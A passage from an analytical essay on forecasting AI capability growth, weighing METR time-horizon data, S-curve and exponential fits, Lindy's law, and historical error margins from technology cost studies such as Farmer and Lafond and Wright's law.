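A ceiling of about 200 minutes (3 hours 20 minutes) was already in doubt when the preprint appeared. METR had announced a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is not one of the 15 models. But the announcement, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, gave an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval includes the ceiling, so this model alone could not refute it.

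Later models passed the preprint's ceiling, but METR measured them on an enlarged task suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised o3's horizon by 29 per cent and GPT-5's by 55 per cent, so a fair conversion of the ceiling is at most about 310 minutes, or just over five hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in the month the preprint came out, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in April. Even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is about level with the converted ceiling.

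The two-part model is harder to test than the single S-curve, whose forecast failed within weeks, because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. At METR's 196-day doubling time, a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025 grows to about five hours by June 2026, when reasoning reaches its inflection point. After that, reasoning can at most double, so if base ability has little left to gain, the total levels off at around ten hours on the original suite, or perhaps 15 on the enlarged one. Mythos is slightly above that, but in a range where METR considers its own measurements unreliable, so the result counts against the model but doesn't refute it.

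None of this establishes that the true curve is an exponential. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, avoided the problem of raw minutes by using item-response theory, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time, and all four fitted METR's enlarged suite about equally well. They lead to very different forecasts of when a model will complete half of all month-long tasks:

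| Growth of ability over time | Growth of the time horizon | Month-long tasks at 50% success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | Exponential | September 2028 |
| Power law | Faster than exponential | January 2028 |
| Quadratic | Faster than exponential | November 2027 |
| Levelling off | Levels off | Almost never |

A commenter objected that data going back to GPT-2 would favour the straight line or a slight acceleration. The author added the older models, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well. The claim of fragility therefore still holds, even though the curve Ge and colleagues used to illustrate it failed.

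### A chain of S-curves can look like an exponential

Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about technologies that multiply one another's effects. They take k components, each following an S-curve, with inflection points spaced evenly at a distance α of at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Well before its inflection point, each component multiplies by e (about 2.7) in every unit of time. Well after it, the component is close to 1 and contributes no further growth. With four components, the product first grows by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, per unit of time. After one component bends, the factor drops to about 20, then to 7.4, then to 2.7, and after the last bend growth stops. The theorem makes this precise. Before the first inflection point the product stays within a constant factor of an exponential, and after the last it is between a quarter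 of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. In between it follows roughly

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²),

which on a logarithmic chart is a line that gradually becomes shallower.

People who expect the trend to persist can point out that growth continues through every bend except the last. Anyone who announces the end of progress each time a component levels off will be wrong k − 1 times out of k. Sceptics can reply that growth continued only because a new component arrived each time, not because a single process had its own momentum. Ge and colleagues say that judging whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming requires knowledge of the field.

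The theorem doesn't describe METR's data very well, though. The growth rate of this kind of product can only fall, whereas METR's estimated doubling times get shorter when the fit starts later. The growth rate can rise in the two-part model because of the "1 +" in its formula, which means that reasoning adds almost nothing while it is small and then speeds up the total as it grows quickly. Growth can hold steady or accelerate this way only if new components keep being added.

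Epoch AI found something similar. On the three measures that showed acceleration, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. This supports the idea that reasoning was a separate technology. It isn't evidence about whether reasoning will soon level off, because none of the eight curves that Epoch AI compared was an S-curve.

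*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for early saturation without relying on a fitted curve. It lists limits on compute, algorithms, data, scientific progress and the predictability of the world, and argues that any one of them is enough to end exponential growth. That is right if progress needs all of these components in fixed proportions. If their effects multiply instead, the others can sustain growth for a time after one stops improving. The post predicts that the limits will take effect "quite soon", but it gives no calculation that would yield a date.

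### Alexander's reply and the 22 per cent

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Alexander replies to Ge and colleagues that forecasters tend to place the end of a trend at the time they make their forecast. Sandberg and colleagues found the same bias in simulations, and Alexander sees it in official forecasts of falling birth rates and of solar power.

Alexander accepts that technologies stop improving. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine and has stood at about 3,500 km/h since, because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one. But a good engineer and a good economist could have predicted that from what they knew about engines and budgets. Alexander therefore asks anyone who says AI will stop short of some level to present a model of what drives its progress. For those who prefer to treat AI as a black box, he proposes defaulting to Lindy's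 law, which holds that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

He gives the example of a visitor who finds a geyser with a sign giving the time of its last eruption. If that was ten minutes ago, the geyser will probably erupt again within the hour. If it was 100,000 years ago, an eruption within the hour would be a remarkable coincidence, because the visitor would have had to arrive at the end of a very long cycle.

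Applied to AI, the argument assumes that the present is a random moment in the life of the trend. Alexander dates the trend from 2019, so it is seven years old. If it ends within two years, its total life will be less than nine years, and more than 7/9 of that life has already passed. A random moment falls in the last 2/9 of a lifetime with a probability of 2/9, so the chance is

1 − 7/9 = 2/9 ≈ 22%.

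The same formula gives a 50 per cent chance that the trend ends within seven years. The formula is a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of surviving to a given age falls as a power of that age.

The result depends heavily on the start date. Alexander also mentions 2017 as a possible start, and he describes the rule as counting from the last time the trend changed shape. On Epoch AI's evidence, that was when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. For each start date, the table shows the chance that the trend ends within two years of May 2026. Alexander's calculation uses a version of Lindy's law in which the median remaining life equals the present age. The table also shows the results for a second version, which uses the average instead.

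| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Median remaining life equals age | Average remaining life equals age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 33% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| September 2024 | 1.7 years | 54% | 79% |

The right-hand column uses a derivation from *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last. If the average remaining life equals the age, the chance of survival falls with the square of the age, so 7/9 becomes (7/9)², or about 60 per cent. Both are common readings of "about as long again". Without any new information about AI, the answer ranges from 18 to 79 per cent.

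The trend can also end by speeding up, as it did in late 2024, which also counts as a break under the rule. The 22 per cent is the chance of a change in either direction, so the chance of levelling off must be lower.

The rule's weakest part is its assumption of ignorance. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, criticises an earlier version by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. When Gott was 46.3 years old, the rule gave him a one-in-three chance of living past 139, which isn't believable because we know roughly how long people live. Caves is unimpressed by Gott's successful predictions because their ranges were so wide that they could hardly fail. One range for the journal *Nature* was 3.15 to 4,800 more years. Caves suggests looking instead at the high probabilities the rule gives to very long lives.

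Alexander's default fails that test. It gives AI's trend a 10 per cent chance of lasting another 63 years. If the time horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would grow by a factor of about 10³² in that time. People know enough about energy, money and the size of the Earth to rule this out, and the same knowledge should also change the probabilities for the next few years. The assumption that the visitor arrives at a random time is also doubtful. People started asking how long AI's growth could last when that growth became very expensive, and the cost may be a sign that a limit is near.

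Alexander offers the rule only to people who refuse to model the causes. It is useful to them because it stops them from assuming that the trend must be leveling off now. But his demand for a model applies equally to anyone who predicts that the trend will reach a particular level by a particular year.

### How much warning a fit can give

Fitting a curve can rule out low ceilings. Suppose the data can show when a four-month doubling time has lengthened to five months, which happens on a logistic curve at a fifth of the ceiling. If the forecaster sees no such change, the ceiling is at least five times the present value, and the inflection point is at least eight months away, or two of the original doubling times. If the data could reveal a change of only 5 per cent in the doubling time, the forecaster would have about 17 months' warning. METR's data are much less precise than that, and if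 the damping starts late, as in the example by Sandberg and colleagues, there is no warning.

Knowing more about the process improves the estimate of a curve's ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues drew five noisy points from the first half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and repeated this 500 times. Their average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they inferred the growth rate and 1.04 when they knew it. They had assumed in advance that the ceiling was between 0 and 2. For AI, a range that narrow could come only from estimates of inputs such as chips and power.

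## How large past forecasting errors have been

Even if a forecaster can't tell from a curve when it will bend, they can measure how far off forecasts that extend the curve usually are. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar modules to beer. For every possible past starting year, they extended the trend of the preceding years and compared the result with what the technology later cost. This produced 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead.

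### A trend as a random walk with drift

Their model uses the natural logarithm of cost, y. Each year y changes by a constant drift μ plus a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t),

where the shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of σ. A technology whose cost falls by about 10 per cent a year has a μ of about −0.1. The shocks are permanent. If dearer materials push up the price of solar modules one year, the next year's change starts from the higher price. An ordinary regression line assumes that the cost will return to the line.

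To forecast τ years ahead, one averages the last m yearly changes to estimate μ, multiplies by τ, and adds the result to the latest value. This can go wrong in two ways:

- There will be τ new shocks. Each has variance σ², and the variances of independent shocks add up, which gives σ²τ.
- The estimated drift is an average of m noisy changes, so its own variance is σ²/m. The forecast uses it τ times over, which multiplies the variance by τ² and gives σ²τ²/m.

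The first error comes from future shocks and the second from past ones, so they are independent and their variances add:

error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term would remain even if the record were infinitely long. The second grows with the square of the horizon and exceeds the first when the horizon is longer than the record. For a ten-year forecast from five yearly changes, the terms in the bracket are 10 and 20, so two-thirds of the variance comes from uncertainty about the trend's true slope. With 33 yearly changes, the terms are 10 and 3.

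The formula assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last. In the data, bad years tended to follow bad years, so Farmer and Lafond let a share θ of each shock carry over into the following year. Such shocks cancel out less often, so their total tends to be larger. For long horizons and long records, a follow-up study by Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, approximates this effect by multiplying the variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). With Farmer and Lafond's value of 0.63 for θ, the variance is 1.9 times as large and the typical error is 38 per cent larger. The correction makes almost no difference to forecasts one year ahead.

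The next table uses a σ of 0.15, their estimate for solar modules. It gives the factor by which the cost could end up above or below the central forecast, with 95 per cent confidence. The columns for correlated shocks use the full formula instead of the approximation.

| Years ahead | 33 yearly changes, independent shocks | 33 yearly changes, correlated shocks | 5 yearly changes, independent shocks | 5 yearly changes, correlated shocks |
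| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.1 |

At a drift of −0.10, the central forecast for ten years ahead is 37 per cent of today's price. With 33 yearly changes and correlated shocks, the range is 9 to 153 per cent of today's price. Farmer and Lafond used the same method to estimate a chance of about 5 per cent that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

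Technologies differ in how noisy they are, so Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's own σ before pooling them. The pooled errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. For horizons of up to 11 years, they found no significant tendency for progress to fall short of the trend. At longer horizons it fell slightly short, but few series were long enough to test this. Forecasts also improved as the record got longer, up to 16 yearly changes, which is a reason not to fit only the latest and fastest stretch of a series.

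Farmer and Lafond set θ to 0.63 because that value made the model's errors as large as the observed ones, but the average they measured in the series themselves was only about 0.25. The higher value may therefore also compensate for other faults in the model, such as occasional changes of drift. It can still serve as an error margin for technologies like the ones they tested, but it may be less reliable for others.

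### Applying the formula to six years of AI data

The formula applies to growth as well as to falling costs. The time horizon has grown 3.6-fold a year since METR's series began in 2019. Suppose the record has six yearly changes and σ is 0.5, so that growth in a typical year differs from the average by a factor of about 1.6.

This σ is a lenient assumption. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also improve more erratically, and their straight-line fit would give a σ of about 1 for a trend as fast as METR's. But that requires extrapolating the fit well beyond DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in their data. With a σ of 0.5 and correlated shocks, the 95 per cent margins are as follows.

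| Years ahead | Central forecast of growth | Factor of error either way | Range of growth | The same margin in years of growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.6-fold | 2.8 | 1.3 to 10 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 48-fold | 13 | 3.6 to 640 | 2 |
| 5 | 640-fold | 45 | 14 to 29,000 | 3 |

The last column is less discouraging than the range for five years ahead, which looks too wide to be useful. A quantity that grows 3.6-fold a year grows 45-fold in about three years, so a large error in its predicted size amounts to a moderate error in when it reaches that size.

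These margins also apply only if the forecaster already knows σ. A forecaster who has to estimate σ from the same six changes needs wider margins, and the three-year factor rises from 13 to about 30. If σ is really 1, the factor is nearly 180.

Estimating the drift more accurately requires a longer record, rather than tests of more models each year. The yearly changes add up to the difference between the first value and the last, so only those two values determine the estimated drift. Dividing six years into 72 months leaves the error variance the same, because there are twelve times as many shocks, each with a twelfth of the variance. More data points do help to estimate σ and to average out measurement error.

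Most importantly, the formula leaves out lasting changes in drift. If the drift changes today by an amount δ, the forecast will be off by a further δτ, however long the record is. METR's shorter doubling time since 2023 may reflect such a change. The 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond tested also went through changes like this, and the pooled results include the resulting errors, so their margin allows for changes as common and as large as those. It doesn't allow for a change that someone has a particular reason to expect, such as one caused by a shortage of electricity or by AI systems speeding up AI research.

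The formula also treats the latest value as exact. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide that a forecast based on the model's 12-hour horizon is uncertain by a factor of two to six from the start.

### Two AI forecasts after one year

METR's data allow a small test of extrapolation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour. Kwa and colleagues published a doubling time of 207 days that year, which implied a horizon of 3 hours 24 minutes for the best model of February 2026. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, which is 3.5 times the forecast and outside the table's one-year margin of 2.8.

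Part of the forecast error may come from the new task suite. If the change of tasks raised Opus 4.6's horizon by as much as it raised GPT-5's, the old suite would have given about 7 hours 45 minutes. That is 2.4 times the forecast for the old suite, which is within the margin. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is also within the margin. The error is therefore only weak evidence that the trend had steepened since 2019.

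The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted was also too low. Opus 4.6 exceeded the curve's ceiling by a factor of at least 2.3. In that month, an extended exponential and a fitted plateau both underestimated progress by similar amounts. Both used METR's data on much the same models, so the two results are hardly independent.

### Forecasting from the calendar or from production

All the forecasts so far use the general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which began with a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, cost instead falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This implies that costs fall because manufacturers gain experience as they produce more, whereas Moore's law implies that costs will keep falling whatever manufacturers do.

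Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law, Moore's law and four other rules on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined time and production fitted past data well, but the extra variable made its forecasts so much worse that they dropped it from the comparison. A close fit to past data therefore does not guarantee that an AI forecast will be accurate.

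Lafond and colleagues ran a similar test of Wright's law and Moore's law on 51 technologies. Wright's law forecasts the cost in a given year from how much manufacturers will have produced by then, and Lafond and colleagues gave it a large advantage by supplying the true figure. It was still only slightly more accurate than Moore's law. When one rule's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too.

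The reason is that production of most of these technologies grew exponentially. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by r each year, and the logarithm of cost changes by ω for each unit of that rise, then cost changes by

μ = ω · r

a year, which is Moore's law again. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimated an ω of −0.380 and an r of 0.318. The product is −0.121, and the drift they measured directly was also −0.121. An ω of −0.380 means that cost falls by 23 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production.

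Swings in output do little in practice to help tell the two rules apart, because each year's output is added to the total from all earlier years, and one good or bad year barely changes how fast that total grows. If output grows by 10 per cent a year with random swings of 10 per cent, the growth of cumulative production swings by only about 2 per cent.

The rules give different forecasts when the growth rate of output changes permanently, which could happen with AI hardware. Suppose manufacturers have long increased their output of AI computing power 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for the period since 2024, and that the cost per unit falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production. The table shows the cost after five more years as a share of today's.

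| Growth of output from now on | Cumulative production after five years | Cost by Moore's law | Cost by Wright's law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5-fold a year | 98 times today's | 23% | 23% |
| 30 per cent a year | 8 times today's | 23% | 51% |
| None | 4 times today's | 23% | 64% |

If chip output levels off, each doubling of cumulative production takes longer than the last. Under Wright's law, a shortage that limits the supply of chips therefore also slows the fall in their cost. Anyone who forecasts cheap computing based only on the passage of time is assuming that the link between production and cost is weak or that output will keep growing.

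There is little evidence on which rule would forecast better in such a case. Nagy and colleagues note that their database has too few technologies whose production did not grow exponentially to test this. Lafond and colleagues cite other research in which costs kept falling exponentially even though experience did not grow exponentially, which favours Moore's law. They also stress that nobody has established that production causes the fall in cost. If research makes chips cheaper and the lower prices then attract buyers, costs will fall as production rises even though production isn't causing the fall. A shortage of factories might then barely slow the fall in cost.

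Forecasting costs with Wright's law also requires a forecast of how fast experience with the technology will grow. *From Sputnik to Starship* uses the law to predict that launching a kilogram into orbit will cost 300 dollars in 2040, compared with about 3,800 today, assuming that payload to orbit keeps growing by 13.3 per cent a year. The forecaster also has to decide what counts as experience. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, found that forecasts with the same learning rate differed materially depending on whether they assumed that experience spreads between regions and between variants of the technology. For AI chips, a forecaster would have to decide whether to count experience with other advanced chips. If it counts, a slowdown in the production of AI chips alone would affect the forecast less.

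### Experts against fitted trends

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared two ways of predicting the 2019 costs of six energy technologies from at most ten years before. One was expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a best estimate and a range. The other was a set of four models that used either Moore's law or Wright's law and only the data available at the time. Experts might be expected to beat these simple rules because they know things that a cost series doesn't contain, such as which designs are about to leave the laboratory.

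The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' central forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC.

But both methods were too pessimistic in five of the six cases. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause is a structural change across the energy sector, caused by policy, markets and social pressure. Such a change can make many forecasts wrong in the same direction, so the five misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Meng and colleagues also warn against concluding that models beat experts in general, since they could compare only a few related technologies over a short period.

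Experts are sometimes too optimistic as well. Farmer and Lafond mention that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three. Overconfidence is a more consistent fault than pessimism or optimism. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviews of past expert forecasts found actual values outside the stated ranges too often. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'.

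Confidence alone has been a poor guide to accuracy, so an AI expert whose range for three years ahead is much narrower than the factor of 13 in the table above should be able to explain what knowledge justifies it. The expert may, for example, know about factories already under construction.

Experts may also do better if asked to rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customising. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that uses past data to convert these ratings into a rate of cost decline. For solar modules, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83 to 100 per cent of the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs. The researchers already knew the history of these three technologies, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance.

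### The technologies missing from the data

The error margins come from technologies that mostly became cheaper. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power and crude oil. They tested each technology's whole record, which a forecaster halfway through it could not have seen. A technology that improved for ten years and then stalled might therefore be excluded, although this is the case sceptics worry about.

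The other two studies have similar gaps. Nagy and colleagues included any technology with at least ten years of usable data, but researchers are more likely to have collected data on products that went on to matter. Lafond and colleagues took most of their series from published experience curves, which they say probably biases their sample strongly. They also kept only technologies whose production was growing.

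Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis 10,000 times, each time removing a random half of the technologies, and the errors grew with the forecast horizon in the same way. Their result therefore doesn't depend on a handful of series, but this test can't account for technologies that were never in the collection. Poor data may offset the bias from those omissions by making the errors look larger. Television sets, for example, got much better over the years, so their prices alone understate progress and add noise. Farmer and Lafond therefore expect cleaner data to make the forecasts more accurate. Nobody has measured which of the two effects is larger.

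Forecasts of AI progress also have a selection problem. People extend METR's chart because it has risen so steeply, and few would have made forecasts from a measure that had stayed flat since 2019. If part of the rise was luck, choosing the series for its rise makes the estimated drift too high. The formula doesn't correct for this because it treats errors in both directions as equally likely.

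## When one technology's trend is evidence about another's

Farmer and Lafond's error margins apply to technologies in general. Someone who cites Moore's law or solar panels in an argument about AI is making a narrower claim, that one technology's history shows what another will do. Technologies improve at very different rates, so whether that claim holds depends on why the first one improved.

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) sorts US patents into 1,757 domains and estimates how fast performance improves in each. A domain is a group of inventions that do the same job by the same scientific principles. More than 60 per cent of the domains improve by less than 12.5 per cent a year, so their performance takes about six years or longer to double. Only 201 improve faster than computer chips, which improve by 36.5 per cent a year.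 In the published version, the rates run from 2 per cent a year for hair and wrinkle removal, a doubling time of 35 years, to 216 per cent for a type of information-exchange system, a doubling time of seven months. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* gives slightly different figures. Because the rates vary so widely, saying that technology improves exponentially without giving a rate is consistent with almost any forecast.

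These rates are predictions from a formula that infers how fast a domain improves from how central its patents are in the network of patent citations. Singh and colleagues calibrated the formula on the only 30 domains where researchers had measured improvement directly, which cover less than 15 per cent of patents. Most of the domains predicted to improve faster than chips consist of software and algorithms, and Singh says long series of performance measurements hardly exist for software. The estimates are therefore least secure for the technologies closest to AI.

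### Gains from making parts smaller

Geometry explains much of Moore's law. If engineers halve a transistor's length and width, four fit in the area that one used to occupy. If processing that area of silicon still costs the same, each transistor costs a quarter as much.

Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, name smaller features as one of three mechanisms of improvement, along with new materials and changes to the manufacturing process. They studied 13 technologies that became significantly cheaper and better while nobody was producing them commercially. Wright's law can't explain those gains because there was no growing production to learn from. Funk and Magee attribute the gains to deliberate research and development. But they chose technologies that had improved, so their study can't show how often such research succeeds.

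AI chips are made of transistors, so they benefit directly when transistors shrink. The pumps and cables of a data centre don't benefit from shrinking, because a pump half as wide moves less water. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent to shrinking is using fewer bits to store each parameter. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI. But a developer who starts at 16 bits can halve the number of bits only four times, to reach a single bit.

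### Dependencies between components

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, explain differences in improvement by how tightly a technology's parts depend on one another. In their model, a technology has n components, and its cost is the sum of their costs. Changing one component also changes the cost of d − 1 others. Engineers improve the technology by trial and error:

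1. They pick a component at random.
2. They draw new random costs for it and for the d − 1 components that depend on it.
3. If the total for this group falls, they keep the new costs. Otherwise they go back to the old ones.

The result is easiest to see for a single component. Suppose new costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the current cost is c. A new draw is lower with probability c, and when it is lower, it cuts the cost by c/2 on average. The expected change per attempt is therefore

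dc/dt ≈ −c · (c/2) = −c²/2,

which makes the cost roughly proportional to 1/t after t attempts. Each success halves the cost on average, but the next success then takes about twice as many attempts to find.

When d components depend on one another, their new costs have to come out low together. Once the group's cost has halved, another success is 2ᵈ times as rare. The cost then falls as

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd)),

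where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component, and equals 1 for evenly spread costs. The total number of components doesn't affect the long-run exponent. With a γ of 1, the formula gives these rates:

| Components that change together (d) | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts | Attempts needed to cut cost tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 10 times as many |
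| 2 | 29% | 100 times as many |
| 3 | 21% | 1,000 times as many |
| 6 | 11% | 1,000,000 times as many |

McNerney and colleagues note that real industries commonly report a fall of about 20 per cent per doubling of cumulative production.

Real designs are less uniform. A component can get cheaper when engineers change any component that affects it, so how fast its cost falls depends on which of these changes is easiest. The component that improves most slowly eventually dominates the total cost and determines how fast the whole technology gets cheaper. In one simulation, a single component improved much more slowly than the rest, and the total cost stayed flat for long periods between sudden drops. The cost fell steadily in another simulation, where four components were equally slow to improve.

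A system's cost falls more slowly than the cost of its fastest-improving part. Suppose a part that makes up 70 per cent of a system's cost gets 30 per cent cheaper each year, while the rest never gets cheaper. After five years the first part costs 83 per cent less, but the system costs only 58 per cent less, and the rest makes up 72 per cent of the total. This effect is weaker in AI data centres, because better chips need less electricity per operation and so also reduce the power equipment needed for a given amount of computing. Epoch AI found that operations per unit of energy grew 1.28-fold a year between 2010 and 2024.

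McNerney and colleagues support their formula with simulations, which show that it describes their model correctly but not how well the model describes real technologies. To use the formula for AI, someone would have to count the dependencies. Tobias Schmidt, who studies innovation in energy technology, suggests a rougher check in *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, an interview with Roberts. He asks whether changing one component means changing many others. A phone still works with a larger battery of the same voltage, but a wind turbine with longer blades may eventually fall apart.

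By this check, an AI model looks complex, because training adjusts all its parameters together and nobody can upgrade one part of the finished model in isolation. But developers can test a new design on small models before paying for a large one. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues based their scaling law on more than 400 training runs. Nuclear engineers can't do this. According to a summary by the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, highly complex technologies are extremely difficult to simulate or test in a laboratory. AI models may therefore improve quickly despite the dependencies between their parameters, because testing a design on a small model costs little.

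### Small units made in large numbers

A factory that makes a million units a year has more chances to correct a mistake than a company that builds one power station a decade. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) found in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* that energy technologies with smaller units tend to get cheaper faster with each doubling of installed capacity. Unit size accounts for about a third of the variation in how fast costs fall (R² = 0.33). A chart by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, shows the same tendency across 41 technologies. Nuclear power is at the far end of Wilson and colleagues' data, and its costs rose as experience grew.

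Two-thirds of the variation remains unexplained, and size may not be the cause of the other third. Among the technologies that use energy, such as appliances and vehicles, Wilson and colleagues found that cheaper units also have far fewer parts (R² = 0.77). Because small technologies are mostly simple, it is hard to separate the effect of size from the one McNerney and colleagues proposed.

In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), Schmidt and Abhishek Malhotra also classify technologies by how much each unit has to be adapted to its site. A solar panel in India looks much like one in Switzerland, but the design of a biomass plant depends on what it burns. In their scheme, simple, standardised technologies get cheaper fastest, and complex, customised ones slowest.

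Schmidt told Roberts that a technology can also be too simple. Most of the innovation that made solar panels cheap came from manufacturing, where hundreds of steps left room for thinner wafers and less waste. A stone axe takes perhaps five steps to make, so there is little to improve. In McNerney and colleagues' model, the axe would get cheaper quickly because every cost can fall towards zero. The model therefore can't predict when a trend will end. Malhotra and Schmidt acknowledge that their scheme has a different weakness, because researchers lack a systematic and replicable way to rate technologies. Until there is one, people will rate technologies already knowing which ones became cheap.

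An AI chip resembles a solar panel in these respects. It is small, standardised and made through a long manufacturing process. With its share of servers and cooling, an H100 needs about 1.7 kilowatts. The largest data-centre campuses companies have discussed would each need 5 gigawatts, enough for about three million such chips, as well as their own site and grid connection. Training a leading AI model is one large project, but copying the model costs almost nothing, and the next attempt can follow quickly. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 72 days, whereas the designers of a nuclear plant may wait years to try out what they learned from the last one.

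### Rising research effort

In McNerney and colleagues' model, as with scaling laws, a steady yearly percentage gain requires exponential growth in the input, here the number of attempts. Research is similar. *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, and finds that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Moore's law looked steady because the industry kept adding researchers, at a rate that works out to 6 or 7 per cent a year.

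Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short reply to Bloom and colleagues, calls it odd to describe this as ideas getting harder to find. After 25 doublings, a chip is more than 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds far more transistors than the first did. That is a fair objection to the word "harder", but a forecaster who wants to extend the percentage growth still has to know whether the effort will keep rising.

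If the number of researchers needed rose by the same percentage with each of those 25 doublings, each doubling took about 12 per cent more researchers than the last. If the industry had stopped adding researchers when the doubling time was two years, the next six doublings would have taken 16 years instead of 12, and the one after that would have taken four years. Moore's law would have slowed gradually even without reaching a physical limit.

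Research also continues to matter after a technology reaches the market. The Environmental Defense Fund reports this about clean energy, based on work by Jessika Trancik, one of McNerney's co-authors.

AI progress also depends on rising effort, but that effort has been growing much faster. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, compute grows 18-fold in about two years and a million-fold in ten. The number of chip researchers took more than four decades to grow 18-fold. An industry can hire 7 per cent more people every year for a very long time, much longer than it can keep quadrupling the size of its largest projects.

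### Four questions for any transfer

These explanations suggest four questions to ask before using one technology's trend to forecast another's:

- **Is the cause the same?** If one technology improved because its parts shrank and the other improves because companies spend more, the first trend is just one example from a very wide range of rates.
- **Does the effort behind it grow as fast?** Effort may mean researchers, experiments or units produced, depending on the cause.
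- **Is the distance to known limits similar?** Counting it in doublings makes fast and slow technologies comparable.
- **Is the measure comparable?** Dollars per watt and scores on an exam don't have the same kind of unit.

If two technologies improve for the same reason but effort grows at different rates, the older one's trend can still help forecast the newer one's. The forecaster should apply the old technology's relation between effort and improvement to the new technology's own growth in effort. Using the old technology's yearly rate of improvement would wrongly assume that effort grows equally fast in both.

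### From Moore's law to AI capability

Axios cites the limits of Moore's law as a warning, and someone who expects AI's trend to persist could reply that the law lasted for decades. Both arguments depend on the two trends having similar causes, but chip density is only one of the things that raise AI capability.

Transistor density that doubles every two years grows 1.41-fold a year. Even if computing power rose in proportion to density, this would account for only a quarter of the fourfold annual growth in training compute on a logarithmic scale. If density stopped improving and the other sources of growth continued at the same rate, training compute would still grow 2.8-fold a year, and its doubling time would lengthen from six months to eight. So the warning is weaker than it sounds. But the rest of the growth comes from sources such as buying more chips and running them for longer, and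 the long life of Moore's law is not evidence that companies can keep increasing these.

AI would also go through the same number of doublings before a limit much faster. Moore's law took about half a century to complete 25 doublings, but training compute growing fourfold a year would do so in twelve and a half years. Epoch AI considered training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP likely to be feasible by 2030, which is about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, or only about 13 doublings.

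The measures differ too. We can count the transistors on a chip, but AI capability has no agreed unit, as Lewis objected. Moore's law does support the more modest claim that an industry can sustain an exponential trend for decades even though each step takes more work than the last. It gives no reason to expect a particular growth rate or end date for AI progress.

### From solar panels to the price of AI

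Alexander's example of the official solar forecasts is evidence about forecasters, so it can apply to AI even if the two technologies have little in common. An argument that AI will get cheaper because solar panels did requires the technologies to be more alike.

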